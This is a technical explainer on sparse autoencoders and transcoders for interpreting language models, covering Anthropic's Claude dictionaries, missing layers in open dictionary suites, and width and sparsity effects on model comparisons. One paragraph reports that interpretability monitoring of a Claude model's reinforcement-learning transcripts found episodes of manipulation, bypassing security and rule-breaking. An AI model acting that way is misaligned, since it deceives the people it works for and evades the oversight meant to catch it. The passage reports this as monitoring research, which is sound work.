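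Common concepts usually had a latent and rare ones usually didn't. The frequency at which a concept had a 50% chance of having one was slightly below

$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{live}}},$$

where $N_{\text{live}}$ is the number of latents that are not dead. When the researchers rescaled frequency by this number, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

| Width | Dead latents | Live latents | Frequency for a 50% chance of a latent |
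|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34M | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

A town that appears once in 6 million tokens would therefore probably have a latent in the 34M SAE but not in the other two. The 34M SAE has eight times as many latents as the 4M one but only a little over four times as many live ones, so the gain in coverage is smaller than the increase in width.

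Some of its dead latents may only activate rarely, since the researchers counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent for something that appears about once in 12 million tokens could easily be inactive on that sample.

The rule may not hold for other dictionaries. It comes from one layer of one model, and the SAEs' training data closely resembled Sonnet's pretraining data. Concepts that were rare in one were therefore also rare in the other, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity in the SAEs' data from the effect of rarity in Sonnet's. The frequencies are approximate because the researchers searched for exact words. The count for the element lead, for example, includes the verb.

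A missing latent also doesn't mean the information is missing. A latent for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Most open dictionaries are much narrower than these three, so this matters even more when a search of one finds nothing.

### Cross-layer transcoders for Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025 Anthropic went from training dictionaries on a single layer to covering all layers. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024, and on 18L, a small research model with 18 layers. The largest CLTs for the two models compare as follows.

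| | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Latents across all layers | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average L0 | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error (normalised) | 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Tokens used to train the CLT | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |
| Training text for the CLT | pretraining data | pretraining and fine-tuning data |
| Version of the model | pretraining only | fine-tuned |

Haiku's CLT has three times as many latents as 18L's and uses more than twice as many per token, but its reconstruction error is nearly twice as large. Anthropic's dictionaries therefore also captured less of the more capable model, even though Anthropic has far more resources than most outside groups.

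Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the 30M CLT to draw attribution graphs for Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are among those successes. These cases are good evidence that Haiku sometimes works in the ways the graphs describe, but they can't show how often.

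One reason the graphs fail is that Ameisen and colleagues take the model's attention patterns as given, so a graph can show that information moved between two tokens but not why. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out how the model finds the word that followed "Aunt" last time.

A CLT can also misrepresent how a model reaches its output, so the researchers treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing activations in the real model. In a general check, the effects one layer after a change had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the graph's predictions (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

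Ameisen and colleagues also estimated the compute needed to train similar dictionaries for open models. A CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B, trained on a billion tokens, would take about 210 hours on one H100, a high-end NVIDIA GPU. One with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B, trained on 3 billion tokens, would take about 3,844 hours, or 20 days on a machine with eight H100s. The CLTs in Gemma Scope 2 stop at the 1B model, but these estimates suggest that a well-funded outside group that can handle the engineering could train one for a 9B model.

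### Latents shared between languages

Lindsey and colleagues first looked at how Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small", in English, French and Chinese. The graphs for the three languages were similar. Latents for smallness and for finding an opposite led to latents for largeness, and separate latents for the language of the prompt steered the model towards "large", "grand" or "大". Of 27 latents in the parts of the graphs that the researchers labeled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts. Only 10 remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed the less influential latents.

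They then tested each part separately. When they suppressed the latents for opposites and activated synonym latents found with an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. The intervention was unnaturally strong, at six times the latents' activation on the synonym prompt, though about four times was enough to change the answer in all three languages. Replacing the smallness latents with ones for heat gave the opposite of "hot" in the right language. Replacing the language latents changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

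These tests cover only a few prompts. To see how general the sharing is, Lindsey and colleagues took paragraphs on many topics and had Claude translate them into French and Chinese. At each layer, they listed all the latents that were active anywhere in a paragraph and compared this list with the one for its translation. If $A$ and $B$ are the two sets of latents, their overlap is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

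the number of latents in both sets divided by the number in either. For example, if an English paragraph activates 500 latents at some layer, its French translation activates 400 and 300 of them are the same, the union has 600 latents and the overlap is 50%. Some latents are active on almost any text, so the researchers also measured the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. If that were 10% in the example, most of the 50% would have to come from the shared meaning.

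In both models, latents near the beginning and end of the model were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle were shared more across languages. This fits the idea that early layers turn words into concepts and late layers turn concepts back into words. Haiku's latents were shared more than those of a smaller model, most likely 18L. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese, pairs that don't share an alphabet. A small model could share latents between English and French partly because many of their words look alike, but that doesn't explain sharing with Chinese.

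The result suggests that sharing increases with model size, but it comes from only two models, which also differ in other ways. 18L has had no fine-tuning, and it may have seen a different amount of Chinese text. The dictionaries differ too. A dictionary with more latents active per token will have more active somewhere in a paragraph, which can raise the overlap even when the model's representations are no more alike. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs helps to detect this, but it can't show what the overlap would be if the two models had equally good dictionaries.

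Haiku doesn't treat all languages alike, even where they share latents. Many of the multilingual latents for largeness have a stronger direct effect on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual but defaults to English.

### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The rhyming result concerns when Haiku chooses the word that ends a line. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku wrote the second, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected Haiku, which writes one token at a time, to start the second line without having chosen its ending and to pick a rhyme only when it got there.

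Much of the mechanism behind "rabbit" was active at the line break, before the first word of the second line. Latents for rhymes with "it" were active on that word at the end of the first line. These latents then activated others, on the line-break token, for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The latents for these endings contributed to latents at the end of the second line that make the model write "rabbit".

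The researchers tested this by suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activating one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They intervened at one token at a time and measured the probability of different final words. The intervention had an effect only at the line break, not at the tokens just before the final word.

The planned word also affects the words that lead up to it. In the graph for the word "like" in the second line, the "rabbit" latents at the line break activate latents for comparisons, which favour "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" latents, the model produced wording that would lead to "habit" instead. When they had the model rewrite the whole line, the line's structure changed to suit the new ending.

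They then activated the "rabbit" or "green" latent in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the new line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's gentle light, activating the "green" latent produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "hare". This is only one line, but it suggests that the latent may represent the animal as well as the word.

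Lindsey and colleagues found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. They say Haiku may not always plan, or the CLT may lack latents for some planned words. The same ambiguity would affect any attempt to show that small models don't plan, especially with a narrower dictionary. Unlike the multilingual result, the poetry experiments covered only Haiku, so they give no evidence about whether planning depends on model size.

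### Dictionaries for newer Claude models

Anthropic has continued to train dictionaries, but it has published less about them. Its October research notes, *Circuits Updates* (2025), describe SAEs at a middle layer of several models, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic asks readers to treat the notes as informal, preliminary results.

One note is about pictures made of text, either from typed characters or in SVG, a code format for drawings. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a latent for eyes is active on the eyes of a typed face, on the circles that represent eyes in an SVG face and on descriptions of eyes in several languages. An @ sign that represents an eye activates the latent only after enough of the face has appeared, and an eye that comes before the rest of the drawing has little or no effect.

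The researchers then gave the base version of Sonnet 4.5 the code for a smiling face and asked for a similar drawing. When they steered against a latent that is normally active before the word "smile", the model drew a frown, and at about half that strength it drew a straight mouth. The note reports latents of this general kind in all the models studied but doesn't count them, so it can't show whether they are more common in more capable models.

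Another note tests a better way to initialize an SAE's directions, which normally start as random vectors. For each latent, the new method picks one activation from the data, subtracts the average of the chosen activations and mixes the result with random noise. The initial directions therefore already point towards regions where the model's activations are common. On a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 with pretraining only, this reduced L0 by about 17% and reconstruction error by about 4% for the largest SAE tested, which had 524,000 latents. For crosscoders, the reductions were about 1% and 2.3%. Groups that train open dictionaries could also use the method, since it changes only the starting weights.

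Anthropic has also used latents to monitor training. *White-Box Interpretability*, a web summary of the system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automatic search through transcripts of the model's reinforcement learning for those in which certain "features" were unusually active (top 1%). These features were presumably latents from a sparse dictionary. The search found episodes of manipulation and bypassing security, as well as rule-breaking in which latents associated with guilt were active. This account is second-hand, and outsiders can't check it because they have neither the transcripts nor the dictionary.

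The summary also describes an "activation verbalizer", an earlier version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic trained to describe activations in words, much as the natural language autoencoders on Neuronpedia do. Its descriptions can contain fabrications, so Anthropic gives more weight to a concept that appears in the descriptions of several tokens.

### Why Claude results can't be placed on a size axis

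Anthropic does not disclose how many parameters its Claude models have. Templeton and colleagues say they withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons, and they also left the units off some plots. The names indicate relative size only roughly and only within a generation, where Haiku is smaller than Sonnet, so we can't tell from them whether Claude 3.5 Haiku is larger or smaller than the older Claude 3 Sonnet.

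Suppose researchers measure language overlap in the five Gemma 3 models and find that it rises steadily from 270M to 27B parameters. They could not check whether Haiku continues the trend, because they wouldn't know how many parameters it has. They couldn't estimate its size from its overlap either, because overlap also depends on the training data and the dictionary.

Relative width is uncertain for similar reasons. The 10M CLT for 18L averages about 590,000 latents per layer across the 17 layers it covers (the first layer has no MLP). We can't do the same calculation for Haiku because Anthropic has not disclosed its number of layers. When Ameisen and colleagues show random latents from the two models, they number the layers of 18L but label Haiku's only as first, middle and final.

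To help others repeat its work, Anthropic shared advice on training cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), explained how it simplifies the graphs, and released the code for the interactive displays. But outsiders have neither the dictionaries nor Claude's activations, so to check a result they have to train or find another dictionary for another model. If their result differs, they can't easily tell whether the difference comes from the model or the dictionary.

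The table compares Anthropic's dictionaries with the open ones closest to them in type and coverage. Anthropic has much wider SAEs and has trained a CLT on a commercial model. But its published SAE work on Claude has mostly used a single middle layer, while Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of five models. The Claude model and the open model in each row may differ greatly in size.

| Anthropic's model | Type | Layers | Width | Nearest open dictionary |
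|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | SAE | one, halfway | 1M, 4M, 34M | Gemma 3 27B: SAEs at four layers, 1M |
| 18L | CLT | all 17 with an MLP | 300k to 10M in total | Gemma 3 270M: CLTs over all 18 layers, 256k and 512k |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | CLT | all | 300k to 30M in total | Gemma 3 1B: CLTs over all 26 layers, 256k and 512k |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, pretraining only | SAE | not given | up to 524k | Gemma 3 27B base: SAEs at all 62 layers, 16k and 256k |
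| Claude Haiku 4.5, pretraining only | crosscoder | not given | not given | Gemma 3 27B base: crosscoders over four layers, 64k to 1M |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAE | one, near the middle | not given | Llama 3.3 70B: SAE at layer 50 of 80, 64k |

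## What cannot be studied when layers are missing

Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with dictionaries for a single layer, but it needed a dictionary that covered every layer to find out when Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses a rhyme. Similarly, Goodfire's one SAE for the open model Llama 3.3 70B supports research that needs only one layer, such as steering, but improving that SAE would not make research across layers possible.

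### Tasks for one layer and tasks for many

Steering needs a dictionary at only one layer. A researcher picks a latent, multiplies its decoder direction $d$ by a strength $\alpha$ and adds the result to the residual stream, $h' = h + \alpha d$. The later layers then run on the changed vector. Classifying texts by whether certain latents are active and listing the concepts a model represents at some depth also require a dictionary at only one layer.

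| Task | Layers that need a dictionary | Suitable kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | one | SAE |
| Classifying texts | one, sometimes a few | SAE |
| Listing concepts | one | SAE |
| Finding where a feature first forms | every layer around that point | SAE |
| Following a feature through the model | every layer it passes through | SAE, crosscoder |
| Drawing an attribution graph | all | transcoder, CLT |

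Qwen-Scope has SAEs at every layer but no transcoders, so it supports every task in the table except the last. Other methods can find circuits with SAEs alone, but McDougall and colleagues list extending one of these methods to larger models as an open problem.

### How a missing layer breaks an attribution graph

In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the graph for a prompt has four kinds of nodes: active latents, the prompt's tokens, reconstruction errors and possible next tokens. The edge from a latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

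$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. A latent's total input, before its threshold applies, is the sum of its incoming edges.

An attribution graph can't trace influence through an MLP directly, so it represents the MLP's output with the latents of that layer's transcoder, plus an error node for whatever they fail to reconstruct. If a layer has no transcoder, its whole MLP output goes into the error node. The graph still accounts for that output, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so it can't show which earlier features produced it.

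Suppose a model completes "The money used in Japan is the" with "yen". A latent for Japan at layer 10 activates a latent for the yen at layer 15, which activates a latent at layer 20 that makes the model write "yen". The layer 20 latent receives 5 units of input, 1 directly from the Japan latent and 4 from the yen latent. The yen latent gets three-quarters of its input from the Japan latent and the rest from a latent for money. The Japan latent therefore accounts for 4 of the 5 units, or 80%, with 1 unit arriving directly and 3 through the yen latent.

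Without a transcoder at layer 15, the 4 units come from an error node. The Japan latent accounts for only 1 unit, or 20%, and the money latent's contribution no longer appears. The graph still leads to "yen" and looks complete, but it leaves most of the prediction unexplained.

Error nodes show how much is missing and which later latents it affects, but not which concepts it contains or what produced it. They are also constants calculated for one prompt, so if a researcher suppresses the Japan latent to test the graph, the real MLP's output at layer 15 will change but the error node won't.

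Errors are a problem even when every layer has a dictionary. According to *what is the functional role of sae errors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, error nodes often carry a non-trivial share of the causal influence, especially on complex, rare or unfamiliar prompts. A missing layer adds to that share. In Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which have no public transcoders, every MLP output would be an error node, and the graph would contain no latents. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* therefore starts from a model that already has trained transcoders.

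### Comparing CLT and transcoder graphs

The kind of dictionary also affects the graph. McDougall and colleagues compared cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with single-layer transcoders on the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, using the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the correct continuation is the rest of the acronym. They counted how many latents each graph needed to reach a given share of the total influence on the output. The CLT needed fewer than the single-layer transcoders, and adding skip connections reduced the number for both.

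Smaller graphs are much easier to read. Ameisen and colleagues report around a hundred active latents per token and up to millions of edges per graph, even for short prompts. Their standard pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

McDougall and colleagues say their results generally agree with Anthropic's, but their published curves are for this one prompt. The comparison also measures only how compact the graphs are, and readers can't tell from the number of latents how a CLT made a graph smaller. The CLT may have represented a lasting feature once instead of once per layer, which is an improvement. It may also have replaced several real steps with one false shortcut, the failure that *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found in a toy model.

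### Features spread over several layers

CLTs and crosscoders are also meant to deal with cross-layer superposition, in which several layers jointly represent one feature. Lindsey and colleagues explain in their work on crosscoders that this could happen because every layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Two neighbouring layers can therefore work almost in parallel, each computing part of a feature.

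Suppose the MLPs at layers 20 and 21 each write 0.6 units along some direction, and later layers respond to the total of 1.2. An SAE on the MLP output of layer 20 may have a latent for this direction with a threshold of 0.7, so the latent stays inactive even though the feature is present after layer 21. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 21 could detect the feature but wouldn't show that two layers had built it.

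It is less clear how common cross-layer superposition is. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream of an 18-layer model and plotted the strength of 50 random latents at each layer. Most peaked at one layer and weakened on either side, often gradually, and many were substantial at most or all layers. This fits cross-layer superposition, but the same pattern could arise if one layer created a feature and the next only amplified it. *fmxcoders*, which proposes a different crosscoder design, gives another reason for caution. It reports that decoder strengths in standard crosscoders are spread evenly over layers, while only one or two layers on average drive each latent's activation.

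### How the choice of layer changes the result

Even a task that needs only one layer may need a particular one. In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team built classifiers for toxic text from the SAEs at each layer of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For each of 13 languages, they used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts to choose latents, and another 1,000 texts for testing. They scored each latent by

$$\Delta = P(\text{active} \mid \text{toxic}) - P(\text{active} \mid \text{clean}),$$

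so a latent that is active in 70% of toxic texts and 4% of clean ones scores 0.66. They kept up to ten of the highest-scoring latents per layer and classified a text as toxic if any of them was active on any token.

On English texts, toxicity classifiers built from SAEs at the best layers of both models had F1 scores above 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). These layers formed a fairly narrow band from the middle of the model towards the end. A researcher with a single SAE outside that band would have built a worse classifier and might have concluded that the model has no clear latents for toxicity.

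The layer with the highest-scoring latent was usually the best layer for classification, or close to it. This makes it easy to choose a layer if every layer has an SAE. Combining latents from several layers helped most in languages where a single layer did poorly.

The best layer can also differ between models. When the team used latents chosen on English texts to classify texts in other languages, the best layers were deeper in the 8B model than in the 1.7B. The 8B has 36 layers and the 1.7B has 28, so the difference may be smaller in relative depth.

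Goodfire thinks steering works best with SAEs around the middle of a model, while classification is likely to benefit from early or late layers, depending on the task. It gives no measurements for this, and the toxicity results support it only partly, since they favour middle to late layers. If this view is right, no single layer is best for both purposes. Goodfire suggests crosscoders as part of a solution.

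Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, studied how many layers a latent spans. They trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from all layers, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. The same latent can therefore be active at any layer, and its activations show which layers it spans. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and three other small models.

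One measure of how widely latents spread across layers is the variance of the layer numbers at which each latent is active, divided by the variance for all latents together. The ratio would be 0 if every latent were active at only one layer, and 1 if every latent were spread as widely as all latents together. Over 10 million tokens, it was between 54% and 88%, and it broadly increased with model size. On any one token, however, a latent's spread was only about 1% to 10% of its overall spread.

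A latent is usually active at only a few layers on a given token, but these layers vary from token to token. If a latent is active at layer 5 in one text and layer 9 in another, a researcher with an SAE only at layer 9 could see the concept it represents in the second text but miss it in the first.

Part of this may come from the method. Each activation can use only 32 latents, so a latent may be inactive at some layer because others were stronger. A feature can also change direction between layers, so a different latent may represent it. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drift substantially, even where a feature stays strong. Lawson and colleagues tried to correct for this with a learned transformation at each layer. This lowered the spread over many tokens and raised it on single tokens, but the overall pattern was similar.

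The trend with size suggests that a missing layer may matter less in larger models. The activations of neighbouring layers were also more alike in larger Pythia models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. But the gaps are in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, which are far larger, so the trend may not hold for them.

### Example: a feature between 45% and 60% depth

Suppose a feature forms 45% of the way through a model and has faded by the 60% point. The table shows which released dictionaries could detect it. The first layer of each model is layer 0, at 0%, and the last layer is at 100%.

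| Model | Layers with the feature | Dictionaries at those layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | 20 to 26 | one residual-stream SAE, at layer 22 |
| Gemma 3 27B (62 layers) | 27 to 36 | SAEs at three sites and a transcoder at all ten layers |
| Qwen3.5-27B (64 layers) | 28 to 37 | residual-stream SAEs at all ten layers |
| Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers) | 35 to 47 | none (the nearest is at layer 50) |

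In Gemma 2 27B, a researcher could find a feature at layer 22 but not at layers 10 or 34. It could have formed at any of the 12 layers from 11 to 22 and faded at any of the 12 from 23 to 34. In Gemma 3 27B, the researcher could trace a similar feature to a specific layer, such as layer 27, and use the attention and MLP dictionaries there to investigate which part of the layer produced it. With Qwen-Scope, the researcher could also identify the exact layer, but not which part of it produced the feature.

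In Llama 3.3 70B, the feature would be gone before the layer that Goodfire's SAE covers. Someone who searched both Gemma 3 27B and Llama might conclude that the larger model lacks the feature, when the difference is actually in which layers the SAEs cover. The only other public SAE for a Llama model of this size, qresearch's for the reasoning version, is at layer 48 and would also narrowly miss the feature.

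The Qwen-Scope paper numbers layers from 1, while its files and Google's suites number them from 0. In the paper's numbering, the feature in Qwen3.5-27B is at layers 29 to 38. Loading the SAE for the wrong layer may not cause an error message, because activation vectors have the same length at every layer. The feature would then seem to form one layer too early or too late. Running the SAE on a few neighbouring layers can reveal the mistake, since it should reconstruct activations best at the layer it was trained on.

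### Ways to fill a gap, and what they cost

The option that requires the least compute is to use the SAE from a neighbouring layer. Lawson and colleagues tested this on Pythia-70M, which has six layers. The table shows how well different SAEs reconstructed the activations at layer 2, measured by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) and the increase in prediction loss.

| SAE trained on | FVU at layer 2 | Increase in loss |
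|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.634 | 4.47 |
| Layer 1 | 0.473 | 2.31 |
| Layer 2 | 0.102 | 0.54 |
| Layer 3 | 0.338 | 1.37 |
| Layer 4 | 0.570 | 2.99 |
| All layers | 0.121 | 0.64 |

In Pythia-70M, the SAEs from the layers on either side of layer 2 left three to five times as much variance unexplained as layer 2's own SAE. One layer is a sixth of that model's depth, so a neighbouring SAE in a 62-layer model would probably do much better. In Gemma 2 27B, the layers between 10 and 34 are at most six layers from an SAE, or 13% of the model's depth, which is close to the one-sixth gap in Pythia-70M. Llama's layer 47 is only three layers from Goodfire's SAE, so a test there would be worthwhile. Distance isn't always a reliable guide, since Lawson and colleagues found a sharp change between the SAEs for layers 4 and 5 of the 24-layer Pythia-410M.

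The last row of the table suggests that a single SAE for all layers loses little, but training one takes about as much compute as training separate SAEs, and results were worse on some newer models. For Gemma 2 2B, loss increased by 1.48 on average, even after extra training.

Sharing an SAE among a few similar layers is a compromise between training one per layer and training one for the whole model. In Ghilardi and colleagues' tests on Pythia, the recommended grouping raised FVU by about 0.015 compared with one SAE per layer, and the loss penalty by about 0.6 percentage points. Quality fell faster once groups included less similar layers, and one SAE for the whole model did worst. Lawson and colleagues got better results with a single SAE, probably in part because they trained it on every layer's activation for each token, while Ghilardi and colleagues used one randomly chosen layer per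 token.

A researcher can run a shared SAE on each layer and note where a latent first becomes active. But each latent's encoder direction is the same at every layer. If a feature's direction changes across layers, its latent may first become active at a later layer than the one where the feature forms, or another latent may respond first.

Crosscoders can link only the layers they cover. In Gemma Scope 2's crosscoders for Gemma 3 27B, the feature in the example would appear at layer 31 but not at layer 16, the next lower layer covered, so it could have formed at any of the 15 layers from 17 to 31. Researchers can already locate its origin more precisely with the SAEs available at every layer of this model. Crosscoders would be more useful for Gemma 2 27B or Llama 3.3 70B, but there are no public crosscoders for either model.

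In the experiments of Lindsey and colleagues, training one crosscoder for all layers instead of separate SAEs also took about twice as much compute to reach the same loss at large budgets. When they limited each latent to a window of neighbouring layers, performance changed steadily with the size of the window, so they found no size that kept most of the benefit with much less compute.

A researcher building an attribution graph could fill a gap with the layer's own MLP neurons. In the yen example, influence could then pass through layer 15 instead of stopping at an error node. Ameisen and colleagues say graphs built from neurons can give useful insights. But many neurons are polysemantic, so the researcher might see that the Japan latent acts through certain neurons without learning what they represent.

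Training the missing dictionary gives the most faithful result, but its latents won't automatically match those of the released SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues note that randomness in training makes latents hard to match between separately trained SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 includes a few dictionaries that differ only in random seed, so researchers can measure how much of a mismatch comes from chance. Initialising the new dictionary from a neighbouring layer's SAE might help keep the latents aligned, and Ghilardi and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs transferred between layers of the same model.

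Each new SAE also covers only one missing layer. Finding where the example feature forms in Llama 3.3 70B could take up to 13 SAEs, one for each layer from 35 to 47, and more if the researcher doesn't know roughly where to look. If there are labelled examples of the concept, linear probes at each layer could locate it without SAEs.

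## How width, sparsity and training data distort comparisons between models

Two models can be hard to compare even when their SAEs are at the same relative depth. Suppose a researcher finds 12 latents about drug doses in a smaller model and 30 in a larger one. The larger model may represent the subject in more detail. But its SAE may also be wider, use more latents per token or have been trained on more medical text, and any of these can change the count even if both models represent the subject in equal detail.

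### Splitting, absorption and rare concepts

Wider dictionaries tend to split broad latents. For example, a latent for mathematics may become separate latents for algebra and geometry. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied splitting using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. In one 16k Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found one latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for uppercase "L", so a count of latents would include this letter twice.

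"A is for Absorption" tested for feature splitting by training a classifier on the latent that best identified tokens starting with a given letter, then adding more latents one at a time. An added latent counted as part of a split if it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Researchers could use the same test to group latents by concept before counting them.

Absorption, which Matryoshka training is meant to reduce, makes general latents unreliable. In another 16k SAE, one latent appears to detect words starting with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", where a latent for that specific word is active instead. The "short" latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But it activates on "short" about five times as strongly as the main latent does when active, so it adds a similar amount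 of the "starts with S" direction. When Chanin and colleagues removed that part of its direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's answer about the first letter.

Among the 16k and 64k Gemma Scope SAEs, absorption was more common in the wider and sparser ones. A researcher who picks one general latent per model and measures how often it activates may therefore get a lower rate for the model with the wider SAE. The published absorption rates are probably too low, because the test counts only cases in which a single latent completely replaces the general one.

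Wider dictionaries also include rarer concepts, such as the Brexit latent in Llama Scope or the London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet. Lieberum and colleagues found that the typical latent was active less often as they widened their SAEs for Gemma 2 9B from 16k to 512k latents. If a larger model comes with a wider dictionary, its latents will tend to look more numerous and more specialised because of the width alone.

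Giving both models the same width doesn't solve the problem. Here are some invented counts of latents about drug doses.

| Width of both SAEs | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| 16k | 9 | 7 |
| 64k | 15 | 16 |
| 256k | 18 | 34 |

A researcher using only the 16k SAEs would conclude that the smaller model has slightly more latents for the subject, but with the 256k SAEs, the larger model has almost twice as many. This could happen if the larger model represents more concepts overall, leaving a narrow dictionary little room for any one subject.

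### How many latents a larger model needs

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on models of increasing size that share GPT-4's design. With 32 latents active per token, the larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew. The paper reports these results as curves for OpenAI's own models, so it gives no conversion factor for Gemma or Llama.

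For GPT-4 itself, they fitted a formula that *The Geometric Wall* (2026) writes as

$$L(n,k) = A(k)\,n^{-a(k)} + B(k),$$

where $L$ is the normalised error, $n$ the width and $k$ the number of active latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, and the second is a floor that extra width can't lower. With the published constants, doubling $k$ adds about 0.03 to the exponent $a$ and lowers the floor by about 6%. At $k$ = 32 the floor is about 0.20, so a fifth of the variance would remain unexplained at any width. *The Geometric Wall* points out that the fit comes from a single layer, and it may not hold elsewhere.

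Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor could come from unstructured noise or from some other kind of structure in the activations. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether features that occupy several dimensions instead of one direction make SAEs scale badly. For instance, an SAE might use many latents to cover one curved feature. If larger models have more of these features, the latent counts of their SAEs could rise much faster than the number of concepts.

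*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) provides a rate for transcoders. With the number of active latents fixed, FVU fell in proportion to width to the power −0.16, so doubling the width lowered it by about 11%. Suppose two models have 64k dictionaries, with an FVU of 0.20 for the smaller model and 0.24 for the larger. At this rate, the larger model would need

$$\left(\frac{0.24}{0.20}\right)^{1/0.16} \approx 3.1$$

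times as many latents to catch up, or about 200,000. If its exponent were only 0.12, it would need 4.6 times as many.

Equal error isn't a perfectly fair standard either. Gao and colleagues note that a wider dictionary can reach a low error more easily because it has more latents to choose from for each activation. Widening the larger model's dictionary until the errors match also brings back splitting. Comparing the models at both equal width and equal error is therefore best, since a difference that appears in both comparisons is less likely to come from the dictionaries.

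Wider dictionaries also need longer training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew with dictionary width $n$, roughly as $n^{0.6}$ for GPT-2 small and $n^{0.65}$ for GPT-4. By that rule, a 512k SAE needs five to six times as many tokens as a 32k one. Gemma Scope's SAEs of both widths were trained on 8 billion tokens, so the wider ones may be further from convergence.

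### Sparsity level and architecture

L0 affects what each latent responds to. In Chanin and colleagues' first-letter test, SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents that were precise but missed many of the right words. At a high L0, the latents fired on more of the right words but also on more wrong ones. The best average scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half, though this varied by letter.

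Which L0 is better can also depend on the measure of quality. Gao and colleagues found that latents in SAEs trained on GPT-2 small were easiest to explain as simple word patterns when few were active at once. The SAEs recovered known concepts better when more latents were active, up to a point. The choice of measure could therefore change which of two models ranks higher when their SAEs differ in L0.

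The activation function also affects how many latents are active per token. In *Llama Scope*, TopK SAEs reconstructed activations as well as or better than ordinary ReLU SAEs while using about 50 latents per token instead of about 150. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs use ReLU, so their average of just under 300 active latents per token doesn't mean that Sonnet represents six times as many concepts per token as Llama 3.1 8B.

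With JumpReLU, changing the width can also change L0. *Cross-Layer TopK* raises this problem with Anthropic's finding that cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) with larger dictionaries gave better results. The penalty in those CLTs controls L0 only indirectly, so the separate effects of width and sparsity are unknown. This is less of a problem in Gemma Scope 2, where the penalty targets a chosen L0.

### Training text

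An SAE's training text affects which rare concepts get latents. If the rule found in Claude 3 Sonnet held for a 64k SAE with no dead latents, a concept would need to appear about once in 65,000 tokens to have a 50% chance of getting a latent. Suppose a drug's name appears once in 50,000 tokens of web text but once in 200,000 tokens of chat logs. Such an SAE trained on the web text would probably have a latent for the name, while one trained on the chat logs for the same model probably wouldn't.

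An SAE for a reasoning model may be trained on long written reasoning, as Goodfire's DeepSeek R1 SAEs were. If R1's SAE has more latents for checking a calculation than Llama's, the cause could be the SAE's training text, R1's reasoning training or R1's size.

The length of the text has a smaller effect. Llama Scope trained its SAEs on passages of up to 1,024 tokens and tested two of them on documents of 8,192 tokens. In the last 1,024 tokens, the error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. Testing one model on short questions and another on long reasoning would therefore add a small difference in error and L0.

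### Base and instruction-tuned models

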